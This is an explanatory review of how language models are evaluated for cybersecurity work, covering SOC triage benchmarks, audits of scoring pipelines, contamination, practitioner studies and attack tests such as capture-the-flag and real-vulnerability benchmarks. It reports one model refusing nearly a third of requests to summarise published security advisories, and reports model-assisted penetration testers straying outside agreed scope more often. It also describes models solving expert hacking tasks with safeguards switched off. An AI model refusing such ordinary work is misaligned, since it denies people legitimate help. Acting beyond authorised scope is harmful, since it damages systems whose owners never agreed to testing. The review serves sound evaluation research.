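# How large language models are evaluated for cybersecurity work: benchmarks and studies of practitioners

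## What is being tested, and why are there two kinds of study?

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now help people defend computer systems and, with the owner's permission, attack them to find weaknesses. Researchers evaluate that help in two main ways. Some build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use them to score models, usually working alone. Others carry out practitioner studies, in which they interview or survey security professionals, read records of their work, or watch them do it, to learn how they use models and what they think of them. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the two methods cover different parts of the same job.

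### The work

Much defensive work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, describe four tiers. Junior analysts in tier 1 triage alerts, which means deciding whether an automatic warning points to a real attack or something harmless. Tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 escalates. The most experienced analysts, in tier 3, handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has detected. Tier 4 manages the centre.

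Many alerts are false alarms, and the two possible mistakes in triage have different consequences. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that nobody may look again at an alert once an analyst has closed it. A real attack closed by mistake can therefore continue. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a senior colleague's time and adds to the overload. A single accuracy figure for a model doesn't show which of these mistakes it tends to make.

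Analysts judge alerts partly by using threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods that organisations collect and share. When an alert turns out to be a real attack, the team starts incident response, which means containing the attack, removing the attacker, restoring the damaged systems and reporting to the people affected.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. Researchers often test models on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) instead. A CTF is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe parts of a penetration tester's job that a CTF leaves out because they are settled in advance: choosing which weaknesses to pursue, judging when the evidence is good enough to report, and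 staying inside the part of the network that the client has agreed to.

Cybersecurity work also includes finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can abuse. An exploit is a working method of abusing a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.

### The public catalogues

A test needs correct answers to score against, and security has many of them because the field keeps public catalogues. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives every publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number so that, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, professionals can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers types of mistake instead of single cases. MITRE's *About CWE* describes it as a community's list of weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities.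 In an example from OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, "out-of-bounds write", a kind of memory error, is CWE-787, and one such error in a particular product would get a CVE number.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10, and in its current versions a score of 9.0 or more counts as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a web page from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, warns that the score does not measure risk. NIST rates the flaw itself, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a given organisation would suffer if they did. If a published vulnerability comes with no details, the database's staff assume the worst and give it a 10. A benchmark that used those scores as its answer key would mark a model down for giving such a vulnerability any lower score.

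MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, based on real attacks. It sorts that behaviour into tactics (why attackers take a step) and techniques (how they take it). MITRE's *Get Started* cautions that ATT&CK documents only behaviour that someone has observed, so a test built on it has the same limit.

The catalogues are also growing too fast for every entry to be completed. The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026). NIST had already stopped trying to add severity scores and product lists to every entry in April, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It also stopped routinely adding its own score where the submitter had supplied one. Benchmarks built from recent entries will therefore have more gaps in their answer keys, and more answers that come from the submitter alone.

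### One alert, five kinds of record

Suppose an employee's account logs in from Lisbon and, forty minutes later, from Singapore. Nobody travels that fast, so the monitoring software raises what SOC staff call an "impossible traveler" alert. Someone may have stolen the password, or the employee may have switched on a VPN, a service that can make a computer in one country appear to be in another. The analyst on duty asks a language model for help.

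An exam-style benchmark might include a question about which ATT&CK technique covers an intruder's use of a stolen password, with four options. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes one such benchmark, CyberMetric, which has expert-checked multiple-choice questions across nine areas of security. Each answer is marked right or wrong. The results show whether the model knows the field's vocabulary, but the answers don't depend on the particular employee or account involved.

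*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which are models that act in steps with tools. The agents get 57 tables of logs from a fictional company, including sign-in records, and write database queries to trace staged attacks, one of which was an account takeover. A correct final answer earns 1. An agent that misses it but finds the last clue before it earns 0.4, the clue before that is worth 0.16, and so on by the same factor. The score therefore reflects how far the agent got. But every question is based on an attack that is in the logs, so the agent never has to conclude that an employee was using a VPN and there is nothing to find. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, is closer to an analyst's work because the agent starts from one alert, searches the logs and has to make a triage decision.

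*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study of 25 SOC practitioners. One, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, said the company already used a language-model application to triage exactly this kind of alert. An analyst elsewhere thought automatic action was worth the occasional error, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, while another thought it too risky. Interviews can reveal uses and reasons that a test designer might not think to include. However, it remains unknown how often the application is right about alerts like the Lisbon and Singapore one, and the researchers state that they report perceptions, not validated capability.

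In a *workplace study*, the alert might appear as one query in a log: an analyst pastes in part of a sign-in record and asks what it means. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 such queries to GPT-4 from 45 analysts over ten months. That is roughly seven per analyst per month, which is light use, though some analysts used the model far more than others. According to the summary in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. The log records behaviour rather than opinion, so it avoids the main weakness of interviews. However, the study covers a single organisation and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the analysts would have handled the alert worse without the model.

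In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit industry body, did this with 148 participants and two alerts, one of them a failed login to a Microsoft account system. The assisted group used a product from Dropzone AI, a company that supported the project but, according to the Alliance, had no influence on the content. On the second alert, the assisted group finished 61% faster. The Alliance's press release also reports that the group was 29% more accurate on that alert, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 85% with the tool and 81% without. The speed figure is the same in both accounts, so it is the safer result to quote.

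Researchers adopted these methods in roughly this order. The tests of 2023 and 2024 were mostly exams, and Wu and colleagues criticise such work for measuring memorised knowledge. Researchers then tested agents, first on CTF puzzles, such as the 40 in the benchmark Cybench, and later in realistic simulated networks, often called cyber ranges. Studies of SOC staff are older than language models. Thurner and colleagues list four earlier ones on machine learning, none of which covered generative AI. The field study of 45 analysts and the Alliance's trial both date from 2025. In 2026 researchers moved further into the workplace. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* is based on work embedded in a SOC, and *It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports a study whose researchers worked as analysts while they built an AI assistant, deployed it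 and watched their colleagues use it.

### Validity, uplift and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. The multiple-choice question about stolen passwords may be a valid test of terminology, but a good score on it doesn't show that the model can do triage. Validity therefore depends on the claim being made as well as on the test, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) splits it into several questions, including whether the tasks cover the relevant field and whether the scores predict what happens in use.

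Uplift is the change in what a person achieves when they have a model to work with. It can differ sharply from what the model achieves alone. Yu and colleagues gave 20 matched pairs of people the same eight-hour penetration test, and only one person in each pair had a model. Those with the model produced more valid findings, and more of them reached the internal network, but they also went outside the agreed scope more often. When the researchers then ran the same model alone against the same network, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. From the solo run alone, a reader would have concluded that the model made little difference to how deep an attack could go.

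Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can let a model score well by recalling answers instead of working them out. Security tests are especially prone to this because many of their answers come from public web catalogues. Contamination is less of a problem for practitioner studies, which can cover work on recent, private data that no model was trained on, such as a company's login alerts from last week. However, participants in these studies may misremember what they did or may not admit to using a model without permission.

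### Three decisions, three kinds of evidence

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what someone means to do with the result.

A security team deciding whether to adopt a tool wants to know how it performs on the team's own alerts and logs, how many real attacks it would dismiss by mistake, and whether it saves time after someone has checked its work. Teams often start from a leaderboard, which is an unreliable guide because a score depends on the whole evaluation pipeline, from the wording of the prompts to the way a program extracts the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers eight security benchmarks and ten models. Under a common set-up, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Workplace studies and trials are closer to what the team needs, but they describe another organisation's SOC. For example, a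 company whose staff all use a VPN will see very different impossible-travel alerts, which flag logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time, from a company whose staff never use one. A small trial on the team's own past alerts would probably be more useful than a leaderboard or a study done elsewhere.

A developer deciding whether to release a model is concerned mainly with what a capable, ill-intentioned user could do with it, and much less with the typical analyst's experience. The developer therefore needs a result close to the upper limit of what the model can do with a good scaffold (the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions), many attempts and perhaps a skilled person steering it. A poor result is weak reassurance if the testers did not try hard. Agent tests suit this purpose because a developer can repeat them for each new model. Uplift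 trials address the concern more directly, but they are slow. The trial by Yu and colleagues took a full working day from each of 40 people and tested a single model configuration.

Governments deciding what to prepare for need to know how many attackers use these tools, how often they succeed, and how quickly defenders patch. Benchmarks don't measure any of this, and a SOC analyst sees only a small part of it. Data from the field helps. Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Over those eight months, 141 vulnerabilities were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attributed the rise to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws rather than a surge in zero-days, which suggests that a government worried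 about AI-assisted attacks should care a lot about how fast its hospitals and utilities install fixes.

Such counts describe the recent past, but preparation has to account for next year's models. Test scores are more forward-looking, though *EvalSafetyGap* warns against basing policy on them alone. The inference gap is the distance between a result such as "this agent solved 30 of 40 puzzles" and a forecast such as "expect this many more successful break-ins", and crossing it takes many assumptions. For now, people rely on judgement to cross it, often by having a panel of experts estimate the risk in a structured way. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores whether language models could replace the panel.

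## What do written-question benchmarks measure, and how stable are their scores?

In the simplest security benchmarks, a program sends a model written questions and compares its answers with a key. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model knows published facts about security, and some also test whether it can analyse a description of a flaw or an attack. Small choices in the testing software, such as when to cut off a model's answer, can change a score by more than the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

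### How the questions are made

Most questions are based on public documents, and many are written by language models. CyberMetric (2024) is typical. Its makers used a model to write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from sources such as NIST standards and research papers, and people checked a smaller set of 500. SecBench (2024) has 47,910 questions, but its makers have released only 3,000. Of those, 661 are multiple-choice questions in English, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a September 2026 audit by Berriche and colleagues. An outsider who tests a model on SecBench's English multiple-choice questions can therefore use only about 1.4% of the benchmark.

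*SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) has six sets of questions about industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power plants. GPT-4o drafted many of the questions from ATT&CK and CWE pages, and graduate students in computer security checked them. One set gives the model a vulnerability's CVE record and a statement about it to mark true or false. Another set has the same statements without the records. The vulnerabilities were too recent for the models to have learned about them, so the correct answer was "I don't know". ChatGPT-4 gave that answer on 87.9% of the questions in 2024, and ChatGPT-3.5 on only 8.4%.

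CTIBench (2024) and AthenaBench (2025) cover threat intelligence with both multiple-choice questions and tasks that resemble an analyst's desk work. In these tasks, the model has to match a CVE description to the right CWE type, estimate a vulnerability's severity, list the ATT&CK techniques in a description of an attack, and name the group behind a campaign.

Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) built *CyberCertBench* from professional certification exam questions, which they collected from websites where candidates share them. After removing duplicates and correcting the answers, they had 437 questions. They point out that candidates tend to share questions they found hard or surprising, so the sample probably differs from a real exam.

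In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) merged three public study guides into a list of 345 knowledge points that an expert ought to have. Practitioners labelled 121 of these factual (to be memorised), 136 conceptual (to be understood) and 88 procedural (to be learned by practice, such as using a particular tool). GPT-4-Turbo wrote questions on each point, and the 11,050 that remained after human review make up the test, CSEBenchmark. Its scoring rule is unusually strict. A model answers each question 20 times, five times with each of four orderings of the options, and gets credit only if every answer is right. A model that always chose B would therefore score zero, instead of the roughly 25% it would get on an ordinary four-option exam.

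### Recall and analysis

Berriche and colleagues had four language models sort a sample of 2,155 questions into recall and analysis. The models labelled more than 95% of the questions as recall in each of CyberMetric, SecBench, the 30,000-question RedSage-Bench, and the computer-security part of MMLU, a general exam for language models. They labelled more than 95% of AthenaBench as analysis. That figure seems too high, since 3,000 of AthenaBench's 8,100 questions form a multiple-choice knowledge test, so the sorting is best treated as a rough estimate.

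The table shows the difference more clearly, with scores for two commercial models that Berriche and colleagues tested in May 2026 under the same set-up. Newer models may well do better.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | General knowledge | 500 | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| SecBench | General knowledge | 661 | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| SECURE | Knowledge of ATT&CK | 1,072 | 93.1% | 94.1% |
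| CTIBench | Threat-intelligence knowledge | 2,500 | 78.5% | 84.1% |
| AthenaBench | Threat-intelligence knowledge | 3,000 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| CTIBench | Match a CVE to its CWE type | 1,000 | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| AthenaBench | Match a CVE to its CWE type | 2,000 | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| AthenaBench | List the ATT&CK techniques | 500 | 66.4% | 79.2% |
| CTIBench | Name the attacker | 50 | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| AthenaBench | Name the attacker | 100 | 30.0% | 42.0% |

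Both models do well on most of the recall questions and worse when they have to draw a conclusion from a text. Their scores also depend a lot on how hard the particular questions are. Each model scores 40 points higher at naming the attacker on CTIBench than on AthenaBench, although the task has the same description in both.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an older study of twelve models. GPT-4o came first, with about 95% on factual and conceptual questions and 82% on procedural ones. The models' main gaps were in specialised tools and rarely used commands. GPT-4o scored 85.4% overall, but this depends heavily on the mix of questions. The researchers generated more questions from longer source documents, so the 88 procedural knowledge points supply 72% of the questions. The 12 points about programming and web technology supply 43%. If each category counted in proportion to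 its number of knowledge points, GPT-4o's score would be about 91.5%.

Some recall tests no longer separate models. On an 80-question version of CyberMetric, Keppler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95.0% and GPT-5 scored 97.5%, a difference of two questions. Specialised exams are harder for models. The best score on questions about products from Fortinet, a maker of security equipment, was 62.4%, while a typical pass mark for a professional exam is about 80%. On ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing industrial systems, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, with 81.1%. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 73.6%. That is a difference of four answers on a 53-question test, too few to conclude that the newer model knows less.

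Keppler and colleagues also made a harder version of their exams by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which cut about half the questions. Removing them spreads the scores out again, but it leaves some exams with very few questions. One of the four exams shrank from 43 questions to 14.

### When an answer can be nearly right

CTIBench and AthenaBench measure how far a predicted severity score is from the true CVSS score, because right-or-wrong marking would penalize small and large errors equally.

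Suppose three vulnerabilities have true severities of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.3, and a model predicts 8.8, 7.5 and 6.3. The errors are −1.0, 0 and +1.0. The mean absolute error, which is how far off the predictions are on average, ignores the signs and comes to 2.0/3, or about 0.67. The mean signed error, which shows whether the predictions tend to be too high or too low, is zero because the errors cancel.

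Mean absolute error is worth reporting alongside how often a model overrates and underrates flaws. If three flaws have true severity scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.3, predictions of 8.8, 7.5 and 4.3 have the same mean absolute error (0.67) as predictions of 8.8, 7.5 and 6.3, but the first set underrates two flaws and overrates none. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, five models consistently rated risks lower than 50 security professionals did. Mean absolute error also ignores the thresholds between severity bands. Predicting 8.8 instead of 9.8 takes a flaw out of the critical band, which might delay the fix, while predicting 6.3 instead of 5.3 leaves it rated medium.

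The two benchmarks also report the error on different scales. The model in this example would score 0.67 on CTIBench, where lower is better. AthenaBench divides the error by 7.7, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100, which gives 91.3%, where higher is better. If the model gives an unreadable answer to a fourth question, AthenaBench's software leaves that question out, so the score stays at 91.3%. Counting the answer as an error of 10, the largest possible, would raise the mean error to 3.0 and lower the score to 61.0%. When Berriche and colleagues counted unreadable answers this way in real results, the score of the open model Gemma-4 fell from 85.4% to zero.

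### A score as a chain of five stages

In that example, the score depends on the evaluation pipeline as well as on the model. Berriche and colleagues express this as a formula, in which the score of a model *m* on a benchmark is

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset of questions and answers. P turns each question into a prompt. I is inference, in which the model generates a response. E extracts an answer from the response and scores it, and A aggregates the scores into one figure. A fault at any stage changes the result even if the model stays the same.

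The ten models in the audit answered 48,662 questions in 23 tasks from CyberMetric, SecBench, SECURE, CTIBench, AthenaBench, RedSage-Bench, SecEval and the computer-security part of MMLU. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the published description with the released software and, where possible, changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. They found 15 kinds of failure across all five stages, and every benchmark had at least two kinds.

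A benchmark's answer key can contain errors. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer is 52 bytes, but the key gives 60. To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues flagged every question where at least half the models with readable answers chose the same option and it differed from the key, 1,140 questions in total. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources and judged the key to be wrong for 238 of them (23.8%).

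That percentage applies only to the flagged questions that GPT-5.4 checked. The flagging rule selects suspicious questions, so the percentage isn't the benchmarks' overall error rate. The 238 errors are about 0.5% of all the questions, but nobody knows how many errors the rule missed. In 65% of the checked cases, the answer key was right and the models shared a mistake, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking the key. The other dataset failure is narrow coverage. CyberMetric, for example, tests almost nothing but recall.

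The wording of a prompt can cause errors in some models and not others. CyberMetric's prompt tells the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a security model from Cisco, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. Under the common set-up, which has a clearer instruction, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%. SecEval's wording led models to give one letter where several were correct. On SECURE, one model repeated the list of options before answering, and the program that extracted answers recorded the first letter in the list as the model's choice.

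The inference failure with the largest effect involves a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the response when the model generates it. RedSage-Bench uses a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that answers immediately, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and the reasoning contains a line break. The response therefore ended before Qwen3.6 gave an answer, and the model scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough room to finish and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer, the score rose to 85.9%.

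Length limits and randomness settings can also distort scores. SecEval limits responses to five tokens (words or pieces of words), which is below the minimum that GPT-5.4's hosting service accepts, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because the scoring program counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. CyberMetric's paper specifies randomness settings that its software doesn't apply. Applying them raised one model's score from 17.2% to 57.2%, mainly because the model followed the answer format more often.

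At the extraction and scoring stage, unreadable answers can vanish from the count. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of the 1,000 CTIBench questions about CWE types. Both were correct. The software ignored the other 998 and reported 100%, when the share of all questions answered correctly was 0.2%. There are three further failures at this stage:

- Different extraction rules can read the same text differently. RedSage-Bench comes with three rules and no statement of which is official, and one model scores 0.3% under one of them and 80.0% under another.
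- Scales can run in opposite directions, as with the two severity scores above.
- A program may read only the last line of a response. On one AthenaBench task, changing the style of the prompt then moved scores by as much as 40 points, partly because it changed what models put on that line.

Aggregation can combine or compare figures that don't measure the same thing. Under the common set-up, Gemma-4 scores 70.9% on the CTIBench task and 78.3% on SecEval. Without it, the scores are 100% and 9.5%, which wrongly suggests that the model is excellent at analysis and very poor at general knowledge. Evaluation software also differs in whether it scores the probabilities a model assigns to A, B, C and D or the answer the model writes. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 86.6% by the first method and 45.7% by the second, whereas Qwen3.6 does better by the second. Benchmarks also differ in whether they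 give credit for naming a group related to the true attacker. Giving that credit raises Llama-3.3's score on CTIBench from 44% to 70%.

An outsider repeating a published test can easily use different settings without noticing. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation omitted 36 of them and contradicted the released software on another 8.

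The worst failures mostly affected open models and small security-specialised ones, probably because they follow formatting instructions less reliably. Scores on CyberMetric originally ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%, but under the common set-up they range from 85.2% to 96.2%. A buyer who saw only the original figures could conclude that some specialised models know almost nothing about security.

### Which model is better?

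If benchmarks disagreed about exact scores but agreed about which models are stronger, these faults would matter less. The audit therefore also compares rankings.

Berriche and colleagues first checked the 23 tasks for redundancy using principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. A single component accounted for 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks separate stronger from weaker models along one general scale, so adding more tasks provides little new information.

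The figure may not fully support that conclusion. By their description, the table had tasks as rows and models as columns, and they standardised the columns. A dominant component in such a table could mean only that all ten models score poorly on the same tasks, not that the models rank in a similar order on each task. Individual results also suggest that some abilities are separate. Under the common set-up, RedSage-Qwen3, a small security model, ranks first of ten at matching CVEs to CWE types on CTIBench but eighth on the same benchmark's multiple-choice questions.

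Models can rank quite differently on similar tasks. CTIBench and AthenaBench both test severity prediction and attacker identification. Berriche and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attackers. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.29 means the two severity tests put roughly 29 pairs in the same order and 16 in opposite orders. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to scoring rules. Chance must also play a part, particularly for the attacker tests, which have only 50 and 100 questions.

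The researchers ran all the benchmarks through a common harness, a program that applies the same settings wherever the task allows, and this produced the ranking shifts mentioned earlier, of at least three places for nine of the ten models. On the MMLU questions, all four security-specialised models fell by three to seven places, and the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old one than to the old one. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, each shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the shifts.

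GPT-5.4 is the only one of the ten models whose rank did not change, but this depends on which score counts as its original SecEval result. The rank changes the researchers reported match the scores only if that result is the repaired 81.4%. With the 0.3% that the released software produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have changed rank.

The common ranking also depends on four choices that Berriche and colleagues say another researcher could reasonably make differently: how to extract answers, whether to count unreadable ones, whether to give partial credit, and whether to use written answers or probabilities. They also turned off the hosting services' content filters, which can greatly affect the results of security tests. Bhusal and colleagues reported that in 2024 Gemini refused 319 of 1,000 requests to summarise the risks in published security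 advisories. If those refusals were scored as wrong answers, the score would partly measure the filter.

### Contamination

A sound pipeline doesn't protect against contamination, because software can't tell a remembered answer from one that the model worked out.

One remedy is to use material published after the model's training data ends, which is why Bhusal and colleagues based some of their questions on CVEs from 2024. However, later models may have trained on those records. If so, "I don't know" is no longer the only honest answer to questions asked without them.

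Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, rebuilt CTIBench's task of matching CVEs to CWE types with vulnerability records from 2024 and 2025. Their model scored 75.3% on the original and 70.4% on the new version. Memorised answers could explain the drop, but so could harder entries or less reliable answer keys in the new version. The fairly high second score at least shows that the model wasn't relying mainly on memory of the original questions.

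Keeping questions private is another option. Keppler and colleagues share theirs only with researchers who ask, mainly for copyright reasons, but the questions are still on the websites they came from. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check the answer key.

### Models as question writers and graders

Exam questions are cheap to generate with a model but take a long time to check. Wang and colleagues paid $234.50 to generate theirs, then spent 672 hours reviewing them. They found faults in 1,726 of the 11,468 questions, or about 15%. The answer key was wrong for 384 questions, 298 had several correct options, and 149 had none. The reviewers answered each question without seeing the source text, which made it easier to notice questions that made no sense on their own and mistakes in the source. After a similar check, Bhusal and colleagues removed between 2.9%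 and 6.9% of the questions from three of their sets.

A model may also do better on a benchmark it wrote. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions in CSEBenchmark but came fourth when tested on them. Wang and colleagues traced 500 random questions back to passages in the source documents, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo based its questions on the documents and not just on what it already knew. It could still have a subtler advantage, such as familiarity with its own phrasing.

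Evaluators also increasingly use language models to mark answers, because the models can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. Wang and colleagues used one to extract answers and found that it was right 92.5% of the time in a sample. Because the model being tested needed twenty correct answers for each question, even occasional misreadings could lower its score.

The audit's common harness uses GPT-5.4, one of the ten models tested, as its grader. To check whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers or made other grading errors, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers of the nine models other than itself on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 still ranked first of the nine. People agreed with GPT-5.4's grading on all 80 answers in a random sample and on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult ones. These results suggest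 that model grading is accurate enough for questions like these, where the grader is given the correct answer.

The researchers recommend that anyone using a model as a grader fix its version, prompt and settings, and keep the raw responses so that others can regrade them. They also want every task to come with an "evaluation pipeline card" that records every setting, the date of any reference catalogue and the known weaknesses of the score. Each run of the test should also report how many answers were unreadable, a figure that would have been enough to expose Gemma-4's 100%.

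### What a high score supports

A high score from a sound pipeline is good evidence that a model can answer clear questions whose answers are in public sources. That ability is useful to someone who wants a term explained or a weakness looked up. A very low score is harder to interpret, and the first thing to check is whether the scoring software received and parsed the model's answers.

Large score differences between models can be informative if the models were tested under the same conditions, but small ones usually aren't. In the audit, Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.7% on SecBench, Qwen3.6 scored 89.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 87.7%. The margins of error are more than two points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain.

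How far this kind of knowledge carries over to practical tasks is less clear. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving four models relevant questions and answers from the topics they were weak on. The models then retried problems they had got wrong on three other benchmarks, which involved finding or classifying vulnerabilities. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 84% of its errors on one of them, while GPT-4o corrected between 9% and 25%. But the models retried only the problems they had got wrong, so the results count lucky corrections as improvement and omit any right answers that the extra material would have spoiled. A second attempt without the extra material would have shown how much of the gain came from the knowledge.

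High scores on general exams are also weak evidence that a model knows a particular product, as the Fortinet results show. A team that uses such equipment would learn more from fifty questions about its own configuration, with answers its engineers have checked. Investigating an incident is a separate skill, which benchmarks such as CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench test more directly.

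## How are models tested on attack tasks?

In an attack test, a model gets tools, a target and a goal, and a program checks whether the model reached the goal. The simplest targets are small puzzles. More realistic tests use flaws from real software, simulated company networks, or products in use today. Models improved so quickly during 2026 that several of these tests can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. However, even the hardest simulated network the UK government has used had no security team to notice the attack and respond.

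Most of the highest scores also came from models with their safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that developers add before releasing a model to the public. Without them, testers can measure what a model is capable of, which may be far more than an ordinary user could get it to do.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that NYU CTF has 200 challenges, five times as many as Cybench. For each challenge, the model typically gets a description, any accompanying files, and a computer on which it can run commands. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the submitted flag with the correct one. But unlike an attacker looking at a real company's network, anyone who attempts a CTF already knows that the target has a weakness and that its author expected players to find it.

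The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a private set of 96 such tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four levels: technical non-expert (a technical background but little security experience), apprentice (roughly one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (ten years or more). No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

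AISI also uses the tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for this. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps the limit for its regular comparisons because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

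### Live competitions

Players often publish their solutions to old CTFs, so contamination is a risk. Live competitions avoid it because the organisers write new puzzles. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered GPT-5 in three competitions for Palisade Research (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025). GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, and 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two.

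The researchers pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a short standard instruction, or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. A person was therefore involved, but mostly to pass along puzzles and error messages.

The rankings include every team that solved at least one puzzle, and some of those teams may have been beginners. GPT-5 solved ten puzzles across the three events. Some of the human teams may also have used AI, since Reworr and colleagues saw at least a quarter of participants doing so at another event. They report that GPT-5 solved one puzzle in 35 minutes, while the human teams that solved it took a median of almost six hours. But that median is measured from when the organisers published the puzzle, so it includes any time the teams spent asleep or on other puzzles.

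### Real vulnerabilities

CTF designers plant flaws where players can find them. Other benchmarks use flaws that programmers introduced by accident, usually in much larger programs. These benchmarks differ in whether the agent has to trigger a known flaw, turn one into a working attack, or find a flaw itself, so a score on one is a poor guide to performance on another.

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can trigger software vulnerabilities. It has 1,507 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. In the main version, the agent gets a description of the vulnerability and the source code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. A program runs this input on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the software. The agent succeeds if only the vulnerable version crashes.

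*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent can pass this check by triggering a different flaw from the one in the description, because a difference in behaviour doesn't identify the flaw that caused it. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer who wants an agent to confirm a particular bug report would count it as a wrong answer, but someone worried about what attackers could do would still be concerned that the agent had found a real flaw.

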